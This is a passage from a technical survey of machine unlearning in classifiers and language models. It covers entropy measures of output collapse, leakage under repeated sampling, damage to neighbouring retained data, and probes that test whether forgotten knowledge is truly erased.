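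The method reduced Zephyr's accuracy on hazardous biology from 64.4% to 29.7%, about the same as RMU's 30.5%. Gandikota and colleagues measured fluency by having a second language model compute the perplexity of the generated text. Perplexity is low when the text is easy to predict.

| Model | Original | RMU | Erasure of Language Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 6.0 | 24.8 | 10.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 |
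| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 3.6 | 3.0 | 7.4 |

They conclude that their method writes more fluently than RMU, but only the Zephyr row supports that. RMU has the lower perplexity on both Llama models, and on Llama 3 8B its perplexity is lower than the original model's. RMU also removed much less there, leaving 49.4% accuracy on biology compared with 33.3%, so it may have disturbed the text less. Low perplexity doesn't prove that the writing is good, because text that repeats one word is easy to predict and can score well despite being the kind of collapse the measure is supposed to detect.

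The right replacement for a forgotten answer depends on why someone wants the knowledge removed. A refusal can reveal that something was deleted, which matters little for hazardous subjects because developers rarely need to hide that a model won't discuss weapons. It matters much more for a private person's data, and so does the risk of inventing answers. Giving a fictional geologist the wrong name harms nobody, but a false biography of a real person could do more harm than revealing that they had asked for deletion.

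## Measuring collapse through output probabilities

Standard unlearning scores can't detect output collapse because they measure only what happened to the forgotten answer. After gradient ascent on TOFU, Li and colleagues asked their model what one invented author's parents did for a living, and it repeated the word "always". The probability of the recorded answer, the overlap with its wording and the truth ratio (which compares correct with incorrect answers) were all 0.00, the best possible scores. A sensible wrong answer would have scored worse on overlap.

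To detect collapse, a researcher has to look at where the probability went, and to do so for many forgotten prompts at once.

### A fallback set and two entropies

Take $N$ forget prompts with different correct answers, and a list of possible outputs that applies to all of them. For each prompt $x_i$, record the probability $p(o \mid x_i)$ that the model gives to each output $o$, then average over the prompts:

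$$\bar p(o) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p(o \mid x_i)$$

Do the same for the original model and the retrained reference. Three numbers then summarise each model.

The simplest is the probability mass on a fallback set $F$, a list of suspected default responses such as "I don't know":

$$M_F = \sum_{o \in F} \bar p(o)$$

The researcher should choose $F$ in advance, or choose it using half of the prompts and measure $M_F$ on the other half. Some output always has the largest share, so selecting that output and measuring it on the same prompts exaggerates its share.

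The other two numbers are entropies, which can be computed without a list of suspected default responses. The entropy of a distribution, in nats, is $H(p) = -\sum_o p(o)\ln p(o)$. It is zero when one output has all the probability and $\ln K$ when $K$ outputs share it equally. The first number is the entropy of the averaged distribution, $H(\bar p)$. The second is the mean entropy per prompt, which averages $H(p(\cdot \mid x_i))$ over the prompts.

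An example with four prompts and four possible outputs shows why both are needed. When one output has a probability of 0.97, the other three have 0.01 each.

| Behaviour | Entropy of the average | Mean entropy per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answering: 0.97 on a different output for each prompt | 1.39 | 0.17 |
| Attractor: 0.97 on the same output for every prompt | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Flat uncertainty: 0.25 on every output | 1.39 | 1.39 |

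Entropy per prompt is the same for ordinary answering and an attractor, because the model is equally confident in both. The entropy of the average distribution is the same for ordinary answering and flat uncertainty, because all four outputs are equally common overall. Both numbers are therefore needed to distinguish the three behaviours. A fourth combination, with a low entropy for the average and a high one per prompt, is impossible, because the entropy of an average distribution is never below the mean entropy of the distributions being averaged. The gap between the two numbers measures how much the answer depends on the question. It is 1.22 nats for ordinary answering and zero for the other two behaviours.

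The example assumes that the prompts have different correct answers. A classifier that correctly labels 1,000 cat photographs "cat" has low values for both entropies, just as an attractor does. For a forgotten class, comparison with the original model therefore cannot reveal collapse, and only comparison with the retrained model is useful. The retrained model can also have a low averaged entropy. For example, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues' retrained models mostly labelled automobiles as trucks.

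With free text, the evaluator must also decide which answers count as the same output. Treating "wrong name" as one category makes a model that invents 400 different names look collapsed, while treating every distinct wording as its own category makes a model that refuses in 400 slightly different ways look varied. The number of samples also limits the per-prompt entropy, which is always zero with one answer per prompt and at most $\ln 25$, or about 3.2 nats, with 25 answers, however varied the model is.

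### Existing uses of entropy

No published study appears to measure collapse by comparing these two entropies, though several papers measure one of them. The word "attractor" isn't an established name for an unlearned model's default responses. Chytas and Singh probably come closest to this use, but they apply the word to clusters of internal activations.

*Boundary Unlearning* (2023) compared the entropy of classifiers' outputs on forgotten images with that of a retrained model. Unlearning with random labels produced far higher entropy than retraining did, which could reveal information about the deleted images. *An Information Theoretic Approach to Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports that retraining without one CIFAR-10 class raised the entropy for images of that class, and that its own method raised the entropy to a similar level. Entropy calculated image by image can show whether a model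 has the right degree of confidence, but not whether it assigns all the images to one class or to several.

*What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) measures how much probability language models put on the few most likely tokens at the points in an answer where they have to supply the fact. Both the original and the unlearned models put most of their probability on a small set of tokens. Those tokens may differ from question to question, so a model that answers normally could show the same concentration.

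The paper treats higher entropy at these points as a sign of forgetting and trains the model to increase it. Zhai and colleagues also aim for higher entropy when they even out the top logits. If such training works for every prompt, it rules out an attractor among those tokens, because the entropy of the averaged distribution can't be lower than the prompts' average entropy. The resulting model may still differ noticeably from the retrained reference, as happened with random labels in the classifiers.

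### A refusal option for hazardous biology

*Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a published measurement of a default response. It adds a fifth option, E, to the multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology in the WMDP benchmark: "Sorry, I don't know the answer". It then reports how often three versions of Zephyr 7B chose each option. The last column below is the effective number of options, calculated here from the paper's percentages as $e^{H}$. It would be five if the choices were evenly spread and one if they were all the same.

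| Model | A | B | C | D | E (refusal) | Effective options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23.2% | 19.6% | 23.3% | 21.5% | 12.4% | 4.9 |
| After NPO | 1.3% | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.4% | 94.2% | 1.35 |
| After RMU | 9.6% | 8.6% | 10.0% | 9.3% | 62.5% | 3.3 |

When the fallback set was just the refusal, NPO increased the refusal's share of choices by 82 percentage points and RMU increased it by 50. Sampling error can't explain changes this large. If the percentages cover all 1,273 questions, as they seem to, the standard errors are about 0.7 points for NPO and 1.4 for RMU. When the RMU model didn't refuse, it chose the other four options about equally often.

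These are shares of choices, not average probabilities. Each question counts only towards the option with the highest score, however narrow its lead. Suppose a model gave E a probability of 0.24 and the other four options 0.19 each on every question. It would choose E every time, so the effective number calculated from its choices would be one, while the effective number calculated from its probabilities would be almost five. The same problem affected the count of top predictions for classifiers that had become undecided.

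The table therefore can't provide the mean entropy per prompt, which matters most for RMU. RMU's 62.5% might mean that the model put nearly all its probability on E for five questions in eight and on other options for the rest, or it might mean that the model spread its probability across the options on nearly every question. The model would have a clear default only in the first case, and only for part of the subject.

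Nobody has trained a Zephyr model without the relevant biology, so there is also no retrained reference. Such a model would have good reason to choose "I don't know", and might do so more often than the original's 12.4%. Without that rate, we can't tell how much of the increase is a side effect. As a rough substitute, a researcher could ask the original model about invented pathogens and offer the same fifth option.

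The refusal is also a default only because it is one of the test's options. When Reisizadeh and colleagues removed the options and let the NPO model write freely, neither of its two published answers contained a refusal. Asked how the United States had planned to use anti-crop weapons, the model replaced the important words with asterisks between slashes. Asked where most peanuts are contaminated with a certain fungus, it produced fragments and then a request for a product description of a kitchen appliance. An automatic judge gave the model a leakage score of zero, which is another case of gibberish receiving a perfect score.

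Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *Unlearners Can Lie* that models treated with gradient-ascent methods, including NPO, or with methods like RMU seldom refuse in free text, even when strongly reminded that they may. A high probability for a refusal option is therefore poor evidence of what the same model would tell a user.

### Scoring by letter or by text

A multiple-choice test can score the letters A to E or the text of the options. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) gives a formula that covers both. For a question $x$, it selects the option with the highest total log-probability over its tokens $a_{i,1}, a_{i,2}, \ldots$:

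$$\hat{\imath} = \arg\max_i \sum_t \log P(a_{i,t} \mid x, a_{i,<t})$$

When the answer is a letter, the sum has one term. According to *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), letters are the default for MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, and for the standard evaluation software. Reisizadeh and colleagues scored answers by letter for ordinary accuracy but by their text for the five-option table, so that the meaning of the refusal would affect the score.

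Text scoring has its own bias toward short responses, because each extra token lowers the total log-probability. An eight-token refusal with a probability of 0.5 per token scores −5.5. A twenty-token technical answer with a probability of 0.6 per token scores −10.2, even though each token is more predictable. Dividing by length would reverse the ranking. *Leak@k* doesn't report whether it applies this correction.

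Unlearning could make this worse. NPO trains a model to assign low probability to hazardous-biology text but does not similarly suppress "Sorry, I don't know the answer". The refusal could then become the most probable option simply because the other four had lost probability. Any short, ordinary sentence might have scored nearly as high.

Gu and colleagues tested a similar possibility by adding an "I don't know" option to multiple-choice questions, then replacing its text with an irrelevant sentence about liking the weather in California. A model that chooses the option for its meaning should stop choosing it after the replacement. They also shuffled the position of each version among A to E. Models trained with gradient-ascent methods chose "I don't know" very often when it stayed in one place, but their rates dropped towards the 20% expected by chance when it was shuffled. These models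 were therefore choosing the option for its position rather than its meaning. Reisizadeh and colleagues report neither control, so nobody knows whether their NPO model would also have chosen the California sentence.

The paper's accuracy results suggest that the NPO model may also favour one letter. With the usual four options, it got 26% of questions right, and this figure stayed the same when a question counted as correct if any of up to 128 sampled answers was right. With eight attempts per question, a model that guessed at random each time would have found the right letter at least once on 90% of the questions. The NPO model must therefore have repeated the same choice for each question. Always choosing one letter would explain both the repetition and a score close to 25%, but the paper doesn't break down these answers by letter.

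If so, the same model has two different defaults, one letter when the test scores letters and the refusal when it scores text. Letter scoring also usually ignores all other tokens. *ICCU* (2026), for example, adds a fifth option, E, to the WMDP questions and instructs the model to choose it when a question matches a list of rules. It then compares only the scores of the five letters. This suits a system whose developers intend E to be the default. But if a damaged model assigned a combined probability of 0.001 to the five letters and the rest to gibberish, the same procedure would still report one of the letters as the model's choice. A measurement of collapse should include the remaining 0.999 as a separate category.

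Rotating the options separates position from content. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* shows a model each question in all four rotations, so that every option appears once under every letter, and adds up each option's log-probabilities. If the score of option $o$ under letter $j$ is a content part $c_o$ plus a letter part $b_j$, the total is

$$4c_o + \sum_j b_j$$

The second term is the same for every option, so the letter preference cancels out, though exactly only if the two terms add. This helps in ordinary accuracy tests, but it removes the preference that would reveal a letter attractor. Someone looking for collapse should report the shares for each letter first and the corrected choices second. The corrected choices could show whether a model that seems stuck on one letter still ranks the correct answer first, which bears on whether the knowledge is gone.

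Another check is to replace the labels A to E with other symbols. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), which studies legal questions, cites work that traces position bias to the probability a model assigns to the label tokens themselves. If so, changing the labels should shift the model's preference. A model that kept choosing the last option whatever its label would instead prefer the position.

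### What greedy decoding misses

Many evaluations use greedy decoding, in which the model outputs its most likely token at every step. Each question then yields one fixed answer, so a model that outputs the forgotten fact in 40% of random samples can look identical to one that never does.

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, argued for testing the whole output distribution. All three later worked on partial model collapse. Their procedure draws $n$ answers to the same question, counts the $S$ answers that leak, and computes a Clopper–Pearson bound. This is the highest leak probability that is still reasonably compatible with seeing so few leaks. With no leaks at all, it is

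$$1 - \alpha^{1/n}$$

where $\alpha$ is the accepted risk that the true probability is higher. For 1,024 samples and a 5% risk, the bound is about 0.3%.

They applied this to the model that Eldan and Russinovich had trained to forget Harry Potter, and counted an answer as a leak if it contained the relevant keyword. Greedy decoding found no leaks. With sampling, the bound was above 10% for 38% of the questions. With too few samples, the bound is high even if the model never leaks, so it shouldn't be read as an estimate of the leak rate. But if they drew 1,024 answers per question, as they did in their TOFU experiments, a bound above 10% means that roughly 8% or more of the answers contained the keyword.

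As a remedy, they added a term to NPO that lowers the entropy on forget questions, the opposite of what Zhai and colleagues recommend. If the model's usual answer is safe and the model almost never departs from it, sampled answers are safe too. This training pushes the per-prompt entropy towards zero, as in the first two rows of the four-prompt example. It doesn't control whether the safe answers differ between questions, so it could create an attractor without anyone noticing.

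Reisizadeh and colleagues extended the idea to repeated attempts. If $S_1, \ldots, S_k$ are the leakage scores of $k$ sampled answers to a question, then

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{1 \le j \le k} S_j\right]$$

If each answer leaks with probability $q$, the probability that at least one of $k$ answers leaks is $1-(1-q)^k$. The estimate averages over all possible subsets of size $k$ from 200 answers per question, which makes it steadier than an estimate from a single batch. One leak in 200 answers gives an estimate of 0.5% for one attempt and 64% for 128 attempts.

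The next table gives their results for TOFU with a 10% forget set and a Llama 3.2 model with a billion parameters. They count an answer as leaked if a natural-language-inference model classifies it as implying the recorded answer.

| Model | 1 attempt | 8 attempts | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
| Retrained reference | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% |
| Gradient difference | 26.1% | 57.0% | 83.5% |
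| NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
| NPO with the entropy-lowering term | 24.6% | 51.4% | 76.4% |
| BLUR-NPO, which sets priorities between forgetting and retaining | 10.9% | 30.7% | 55.2% |
| Partial model collapse | 1.0% | 4.7% | 14.9% |
| RULE, their own method | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.1% |

Reisizadeh and colleagues read the rising figures as proof that unlearned models retain the information. But the reference, which was never trained on the forgotten answers, still produced a matching one for 62% of the questions within 128 attempts. Many of the answers can be guessed, such as an author's genre, which has few possibilities. Only the excess over the reference is therefore evidence of remaining knowledge, and for NPO that excess is 12 points at 128 attempts. BLUR-NPO leaks less than the reference in all three columns.

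The entropy-lowering term didn't help here either, since NPO leaked slightly more with it than without. Scholten and colleagues reported clear benefits, but they used a different model and measured leakage by shared wording.

Greedy decoding can distort a comparison between models even when it finds some leaks. NPO leaked 2.3 times as often as the reference under greedy decoding (19.0% against 8.3%) but only 1.2 times as often under sampling (20.5% against 16.8%). NPO's average changed little because two shifts nearly cancelled. Questions that had not leaked under greedy decoding leaked in 10.7% of samples, while those that had leaked did so in only 62.4%.

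The sampling settings can hide the same information. Temperature controls how flat the distribution is, and top-$p$ keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of $p$. At a temperature of 1 but a top-$p$ of 0.2, the leak rate on TOFU hardly rose with more attempts. This is expected, because whenever the most likely token has a probability above 0.2, it is the only candidate, and sampling becomes greedy decoding. Both settings should be 1 when calculating the entropies of the model's own distribution.

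Once a model samples an unlikely token from a forgotten answer, the rest of the answer can become much more probable. In a test on news articles, the model had unlearned the £45.50 price of a driving test in Northern Ireland. After the pound sign, it gave the digit 4 a probability of only 18%, but later parts of the price had probabilities of 64% and 86%. These figures come from just two leaking answers among 500 samples.

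A model can also collapse onto a default response and still leak forgotten answers. Suppose a model refuses every forgotten question with probability 0.999 and gives the correct answer otherwise. With 400 questions, its two entropies are both below 0.02 nats, indicating an almost complete collapse, but 128 attempts at a single question would still produce the correct answer at least once with a probability of 12%.

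Leak@$k$ has the reverse gap, because it measures only how often the correct answer appears, not what replaces it. RULE samples answers from the model during unlearning, adds the leaking ones to the forget set and trains again. This lowered the leak rate to 4.1%, far below the reference's 62.2%, a difference that might help someone detect the unlearning. Part of RULE's success may come from using the same inference model to pick the training examples and to score the result. The leak rate also does not show whether the remaining answers are 400 different inventions or one sentence repeated 400 times. Sorting the 200 samples that Reisizadeh and colleagues drew for each question into groups would be enough to find out.

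## Selectivity: does the default spread to what should be kept?

Even an intended default response is a side effect when the model gives it to questions it should still answer. Researchers usually check for this by measuring average accuracy over a retain set, but that average changes little if only a few retained subjects are affected.

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, tested a case where average retain accuracy is almost useless. They deleted half of the 500 couch images from CIFAR-100's training set. The other 250 make up about 0.5% of the remaining images, so a model that misclassified all of them would lose only half a percentage point of retain accuracy. The table gives the percentage of images each model classified correctly, averaged over five runs.

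| Method | All retained images | Retained couches | Deleted couches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 99.9% | 99.7% | 47.4% |
| Influence unlearning, which estimates how the weights would change without the deleted images | 99.6% | 74.6% | 70.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 98.6% | 66.6% | 68.6% |
| SalUn | 94.3% | 81.2% | 67.2% |
| Random relabelling | 94.6% | 88.2% | 73.2% |
| Local teacher distillation, their own method | 99.4% | 97.4% | 53.4% |

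Influence unlearning is only 0.3 points below the reference on average, but it is 25 points below on the retained couches. Gradient ascent is 1.3 points below on average and 33 points below on the retained couches. The reference does 52 points better on the retained couches than on the deleted ones, while gradient ascent does slightly worse on the retained ones. Gradient ascent therefore made the model worse at couches in general and hardly distinguished the photographs it was supposed to forget from those it was supposed to keep.

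The results on new photographs of couches are harder to interpret. Gradient ascent got 31% of them right and the reference 50%. Random relabelling also scored 50%, but two errors may have cancelled out. The edited model had originally learned from all 500 couches and the reference from only 250, so the edited model could lose some of its ability and still match the reference.

None of these figures shows which labels the model gave the misclassified couches. If it labeled most of them "chair", and did the same with the deleted couches, then the default spread. If the wrong labels were scattered across many classes, the model was damaged in a different way.

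### Why damage concentrates near the forget set

Dolgova and Stich also sorted images by how similar their internal features were to those of the deleted couches. The most similar images deviated most from the reference, in both the training and the test data. Likewise, when they deleted the digit 9 from MNIST, the digits with features closest to those of 9 lost the most accuracy. Testing retained examples similar to the deleted ones is therefore much more likely to find damage than testing random retained examples.

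Their explanation starts with linear regression, where the model predicts $\langle x, \theta\rangle$ for an input $x$ and weights $\theta$. Let $x_f$ be the single deleted point and $e_f$ the original model's error on it. A step of gradient ascent on the squared error moves the weights along $x_f$, which makes that error larger. The step also shifts the prediction for any other point $x_q$, in proportion to its overlap with $x_f$. After $T$ steps of size $\eta$, the error on $x_q$ has changed by

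$$\frac{\langle x_q, x_f\rangle}{\|x_f\|^2}\left[(1+2\eta\|x_f\|^2)^T - 1\right] e_f$$

The bracket grows exponentially with the number of steps, but it is the same for every $x_q$. Only the overlap differs. Dolgova and Stich prove that the expected squared error on a retained point exceeds the retrained model's by

$$\langle x_q, x_f\rangle^2 \, c\,\sigma^2$$

plus a term that shrinks as the dataset grows. Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the data, and $c$ doesn't depend on $x_q$. Because the overlap is squared, a retained point with an overlap of 0.9 suffers nine times as much excess error as one with an overlap of 0.3.

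One analysis of random relabelling uses two-class logistic regression. If training uses only the forget set and runs to convergence, the expected logit goes to zero for every input, which corresponds to a probability of 50% for each class. In this simplified model, the uniform default meant for the forget set therefore spreads to all inputs.

Adding the whole retain set to the training only partly stops the default from spreading. In the limit of very weak weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the unlearned model matches the retrained one on every retained training example but can still differ on new examples whose features overlap with those of the forget set. An evaluation that reuses the retain examples from training could miss this damage completely.

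Training on real networks stops well short of this limit. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, random relabelling matched the reference better on new couches than on retained training couches, the reverse of what the theory predicts at convergence. The model had reached only 94.6% accuracy on the retain set, so training hadn't finished repairing it.

Dolgova and Stich blame the replacement labels, which contradict what a retrained model would predict. To fix this, they train a small network on the retained images most similar to the forget set and use its predictions as the new labels. That network correctly classified 47.9% of the deleted couch images, close to the reference's 47.4%, though it had never seen them. When they trained it on randomly chosen retained images instead, it classified only 0.3% correctly. The final model's accuracy on new couch images was still 6.6 points below the reference's,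 so the method reduces the local damage but doesn't eliminate it.

### Whether a trained refusal spreads

Language models allow a more direct test, because developers can train a specific default and then check whether it appears in answers to questions the model should still answer. *Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) introduced JensUn, which trains a model to answer forgotten questions with "No idea". A second loss keeps its answers to retained questions close to the original model's.

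Both losses use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The more common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which pushes hardest when the model gives the refusal almost no probability, as it does at the start. If $q$ is the probability of the next refusal token, the total size of the gradient on the logits is

$$\text{KL: } 2(1-q), \qquad \text{JS: } q(1-q)\ln\frac{1+q}{q}$$

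With $q = 0.001$, these come to about 2.0 and 0.007. The retain loss has no gradient at the start because the model hasn't changed yet, so it does not counteract a strong initial push towards the refusal. Singh and colleagues argue that JensUn avoids early damage by starting gently.

They built a dataset of 100 questions to forget and 500 to retain, centred on five historical subjects such as the Salem witch trials and the Cod Wars, a series of fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland. The retained questions cover related matters. After applying unlearning to a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, they asked it 400 of the retained questions in ten wordings each. Of the 4,000 answers, 3.4% were refusals and another 0.8% were repeated fragments of a refusal. The exact phrase "No idea" never appeared.

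The rate varied a lot by subject:

- Space missions, near the *Challenger* disaster: 0.5%
- Eruptions and earthquakes, near Krakatoa: 0.9%
- Questions near the Salem witch trials: 2.8%
- Questions near the Cod Wars: 9.0%

All the refusals came from about 47 questions, and the model never refused the other 88.2%, however they were worded.

This is good evidence that the refusal didn't take over the surrounding subjects. It is weaker evidence about neighbours in general, because the 400 questions came from the retain set. The model was trained to give its original answers to them, though not in all of these wordings, so the refusal rate on unfamiliar neighbours could be higher than 4.2%. Singh and colleagues also give no refusal rate for the original model, which answered only about half of these questions correctly and may already have refused some of them, so unlearning may have added less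 than 4.2%.

Another of their experiments suggests that unlearning does more harm to unfamiliar neighbours. They used RWKU, a benchmark about famous people, to make Phi-3 Mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, forget ten subjects. The retained questions used for testing were completely different from the retained text used in training. Accuracy on the neighbouring questions fell from 60.8% to 42.4%, and on fill-in-the-blank versions from 59.6% to 40.8%. The unlearned model answered general instructions as well as the original did. The paper doesn't break down the lost answers into refusals and ordinary mistakes.

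Other methods spread a worse default much further. The next table, again for the historical questions, shows results on 100 retained questions kept out of training, on the MMLU test of general knowledge, and on general instructions, where another language model judged the answers against the original model's. A win rate of 0.50 means the judge rated both models' answers equally highly.

| Method | Retained questions correct | MMLU | Win rate |
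|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60.1% | 59.6% | 0.50 |
| JensUn, their own method | 56.0% | 57.7% | 0.48 |
| RMU | 59.1% | 49.6% | 0.37 |
| NPO | 44.8% | 57.6% | 0.27 |
| Gradient difference | 46.8% | 57.5% | 0.22 |
| SimNPO | 50.4% | 57.7% | 0.10 |

SimNPO and JensUn have identical MMLU scores, yet the judge almost always preferred the original model's answers to SimNPO's. MMLU only requires a model to rank four options, and a model can still do that after it has lost the ability to write a paragraph. Singh and colleagues attribute gradient difference's low win rate largely to answers that repeat a single token. A degenerate default had therefore spread to instructions unrelated to Salem or Krakatoa, and the MMLU score barely reflected this.

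### Ordinary words in unrelated text

Unlearning can also damage how a model uses individual words in other text. Gradient ascent and NPO both penalise the ordinary words in a forget set along with the distinctive ones, which is partly why Eldan and Russinovich avoided gradient ascent. A model that has to forget that John Doe is a carpenter should still be able to predict the word "carpenter" in an article about furniture.

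Scholten and colleagues tested this with 100 passages from Wikipedia. For each token that also appeared in TOFU's forget set, they compared its probability under an unlearned model with its probability under a model trained only on the retain set. After NPO, the unlearned model's probability was 0.12 lower on average, and many tokens that the context made almost certain fell from near 1 to near 0. After partial model collapse, their own method, the differences were small and centred on zero.

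An average drop of 12 percentage points on unrelated text is large, and the comparison with a model that never saw the forget set rules out most explanations other than unlearning. But NPO was the only earlier method in this comparison, and its results depend heavily on how long and how aggressively one trains with it. The test also tracks only the tokens that lost probability, not the ones that gained it. If the same few tokens gained it in passage after passage, they would be a default that had spread to ordinary prose.

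### A selectivity score for internal features

The tests so far compare outputs. Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions*, define selectivity from a classifier's internal activations instead. At each layer $\ell$, they train one linear probe to tell forgotten classes from retained ones and another to tell the retained classes apart. Then they compute

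$$\text{Selectivity}_\ell = \left(\text{AUC}^{\text{orig}}_{\text{forget},\ell} - \text{AUC}^{\text{new}}_{\text{forget},\ell}\right) - \left(\text{ACC}^{\text{orig}}_{\text{retain},\ell} - \text{ACC}^{\text{new}}_{\text{retain},\ell}\right)$$

The AUC is the probability that the probe scores a random forgotten image above a random retained one, so 0.5 is chance level. ACC is the probe's accuracy on the retained classes. For example, if the AUC falls from 0.98 to 0.70 and the ACC falls from 0.90 to 0.88, selectivity is 0.28 − 0.02 = 0.26. A negative value means the edit harmed the retained classes more than it hid the forgotten one.

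Their own method, DAMP, averages the activations for each class at each layer. It takes the part of the forgotten class's average that no combination of the retained classes' averages can reproduce and makes the next layer less sensitive to that direction. The edits are stronger in deeper layers, where features are more specific to a class.

They tested it on CIFAR-10, forgetting one class at a time. The table shows accuracy on the retained classes for a small convolutional network and the larger ResNet-18. Every edited model in the table scored zero on the forgotten class.

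| Method | Small network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 89.6% | 84.8% |
| Retrained reference | 90.7% | 86.0% |
| Logit masking, which only blocks the forgotten class at the output | 90.9% | 86.8% |
| Random relabelling | 90.4% | 86.3% |
| DAMP | 90.3% | 86.2% |
| SalUn | 90.6% | 64.0% |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 81.6% | 59.1% |

Logit masking changes no weights, but it raises retain accuracy above the original model's because a deer can no longer be misclassified as a cat once "cat" is masked. Unlearning can therefore slightly damage a model's features and still leave its retain accuracy above the original's. The masked model is the fairer comparison, and DAMP's retain accuracy was about 0.6 points lower than the masked model's in both networks.

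DAMP, random relabelling and logit masking are almost equal on these accuracies, but their selectivity scores differ. Logit masking must score exactly zero at every layer because it doesn't change any activations. When Hatami and colleagues removed cats and dogs from the small network, earlier methods had weak, near-zero or negative selectivity, while DAMP scored much higher and came closer to the reference.

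The right target is the retrained reference's score, not the maximum, because a network that never saw a cat may still have features that separate cats from trucks. The formula also averages over all the retained classes. If removing "cat" ruined "dog" and spared the other eight, the second term would be small, and the score would barely reflect the damage, just as average accuracy would.

### Shared features and entanglement

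Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, attribute the damage to neighbours to features that the target shares with much other text. There are many ways to make "Paris" less likely after "The capital of France is". The model could lose the fact, the meaning of "capital", or the tendency to give an answer after "is".

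They computed the weight update for unlearning this fact in a small Llama model and compared it with the updates for other facts, using cosine similarity as a measure of disruption. By this measure, unlearning Paris disrupts "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly as the target. Facts about unrelated subjects, such as what diamonds contain, scored around 8%. The Paris fact scored only 54% in German and 16% in Russian, so the update disrupts an English sentence about Madrid more than it disrupts the target fact in either language.

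The arithmetic of a single layer shows where the similarity comes from. For one token, the update is the product of the layer's incoming activation $a$ and the gradient $g$ that flows back to it, so for two facts

$$\cos(\Delta W, \Delta W') = \cos(a, a')\,\cos(g, g')$$

The disruption is strong only when both factors are large, and removing the shared part of either factor reduces it. This is close to the overlap $\langle x_q, x_f\rangle$ in linear regression, and is a concrete case of the shared-weights term $\mathcal{K}$ in Ren and Sutherland's framework. The disruption is also predicted from the first small step, and Sondej and Yang did not measure how often the model would fail to name Madrid.

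As a test, they used a third fact, that Rome is the capital of Italy, to find the rows and columns of the weight matrix that capital-city sentences share. Leaving these out of the update for Paris reduced the disruption of the Madrid fact from 33% to 5% of the effect on a paraphrase of the Paris fact. Their full method doesn't need a third fact. Before computing each update, it removes the most common directions in the activations and gradients.

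Sondej and Yang then unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity from Llama 3.1 8B, stopping when the loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%. With the same limit, no earlier method lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point, so they allowed those methods a rise of 3%. After an attempt to retrain the knowledge, their own method had still reduced accuracy 80 times as much as the best alternative on biology and 30 times as much on cybersecurity. These ratios are so large partly because the alternatives achieved so little. Loss on Wikipedia text is also the kind of test that missed the couches. It is an average over every subject, so a rise of 0.1% could hide serious damage to, say, harmless virology.

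Filtering out shared features helps only if the target also has features of its own to remove. Paris and Madrid share a sentence pattern, but the model can distinguish France from Spain. Entanglement is harder to handle because the target and its neighbour depend on the same features for both content and form. With the deleted and retained couches, a filter that protected every feature used for the retained couches would block most of the update. DAMP has the same limit, because it makes no edit at a layer where the retained averages can fully reproduce the forgotten average.

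The results by distance fit this account, since the damage was greatest for the digits most like 9 and the images most like the deleted couches. But they don't separate entanglement from shared form, because the examples closest to the forgotten data usually overlap with it in both ways. The difference matters in practice because a better filter can protect Madrid, while protecting the retained couches may require a different training target for the deleted ones, such as the labels from Dolgova and Stich's small network.

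## Looking inside: is the knowledge erased or suppressed?

A filter that protects shared features also leaves in the model whatever those features encode about the target, and the model's answers can't show how much that is. Suppose a classifier labels every forgotten cat "dog". The network may have lost the features that distinguish cats from dogs, or it may still compute them and have an output layer that labels cats "dog", and its answers would be the same in both cases. Image generators raised the same question, since an edit could steer prompts away from a concept the model could still draw.

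Even if an unlearned model's outputs exactly matched the retrained reference's, that wouldn't show whether the knowledge was erased or suppressed. For example, we could take a reference model that never saw a cat, add an internal number that is 1 for cats and 0 for everything else, and have the output layer ignore it. The model's answers would stay the same, but it would now contain a perfect cat detector. More generally, *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) proves that a model can match the reference's output on every example in a dataset and still represent the examples differently inside.

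Researchers therefore use tests that look past the answers:

| Test | Prediction if the knowledge is gone | Prediction if the model only blocks the output |
|---|---|---|
| Train a linear probe on the internal activations | The probe does no better than one trained on the retrained reference | The probe does better |
| Restore a small part of the original network | The answers stay wrong | Correct answers return, and only for the right inputs |
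| Fine-tune the model briefly | The knowledge returns no faster than a retrained model learns it | The knowledge returns much faster |

Comparing against a retrained model matters as much here as it did for sampled answers, where a model never trained on TOFU's forgotten authors still "leaked" many of the answers.

### Features that remain after the answer has gone

In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) tested image classifiers with linear probes. After unlearning, they froze each network, replaced its output layer with a new linear one, and trained that layer on images of all the classes, including the forgotten ones. The table shows how many forgotten images the probe classified correctly for the five methods that removed the classes from the output in all three tests. With their own output layers, these models recognised at most 10% of the forgotten images, and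 usually fewer than 1%.

| Model | CIFAR-10, one class | CIFAR-100, one class | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94% | 75% | 66% |
| Retrained reference | 77% | 85% | 30% |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 67% | 67% | 55% |
| SCRUB | 75% | 72% | 57% |
| UNSIR, which trains on noise that maximises the error and then repairs the model | 85% | 74% | 61% |
| Random relabelling | 92% | 79% | 58% |
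| SalUn | 93% | 78% | 57% |

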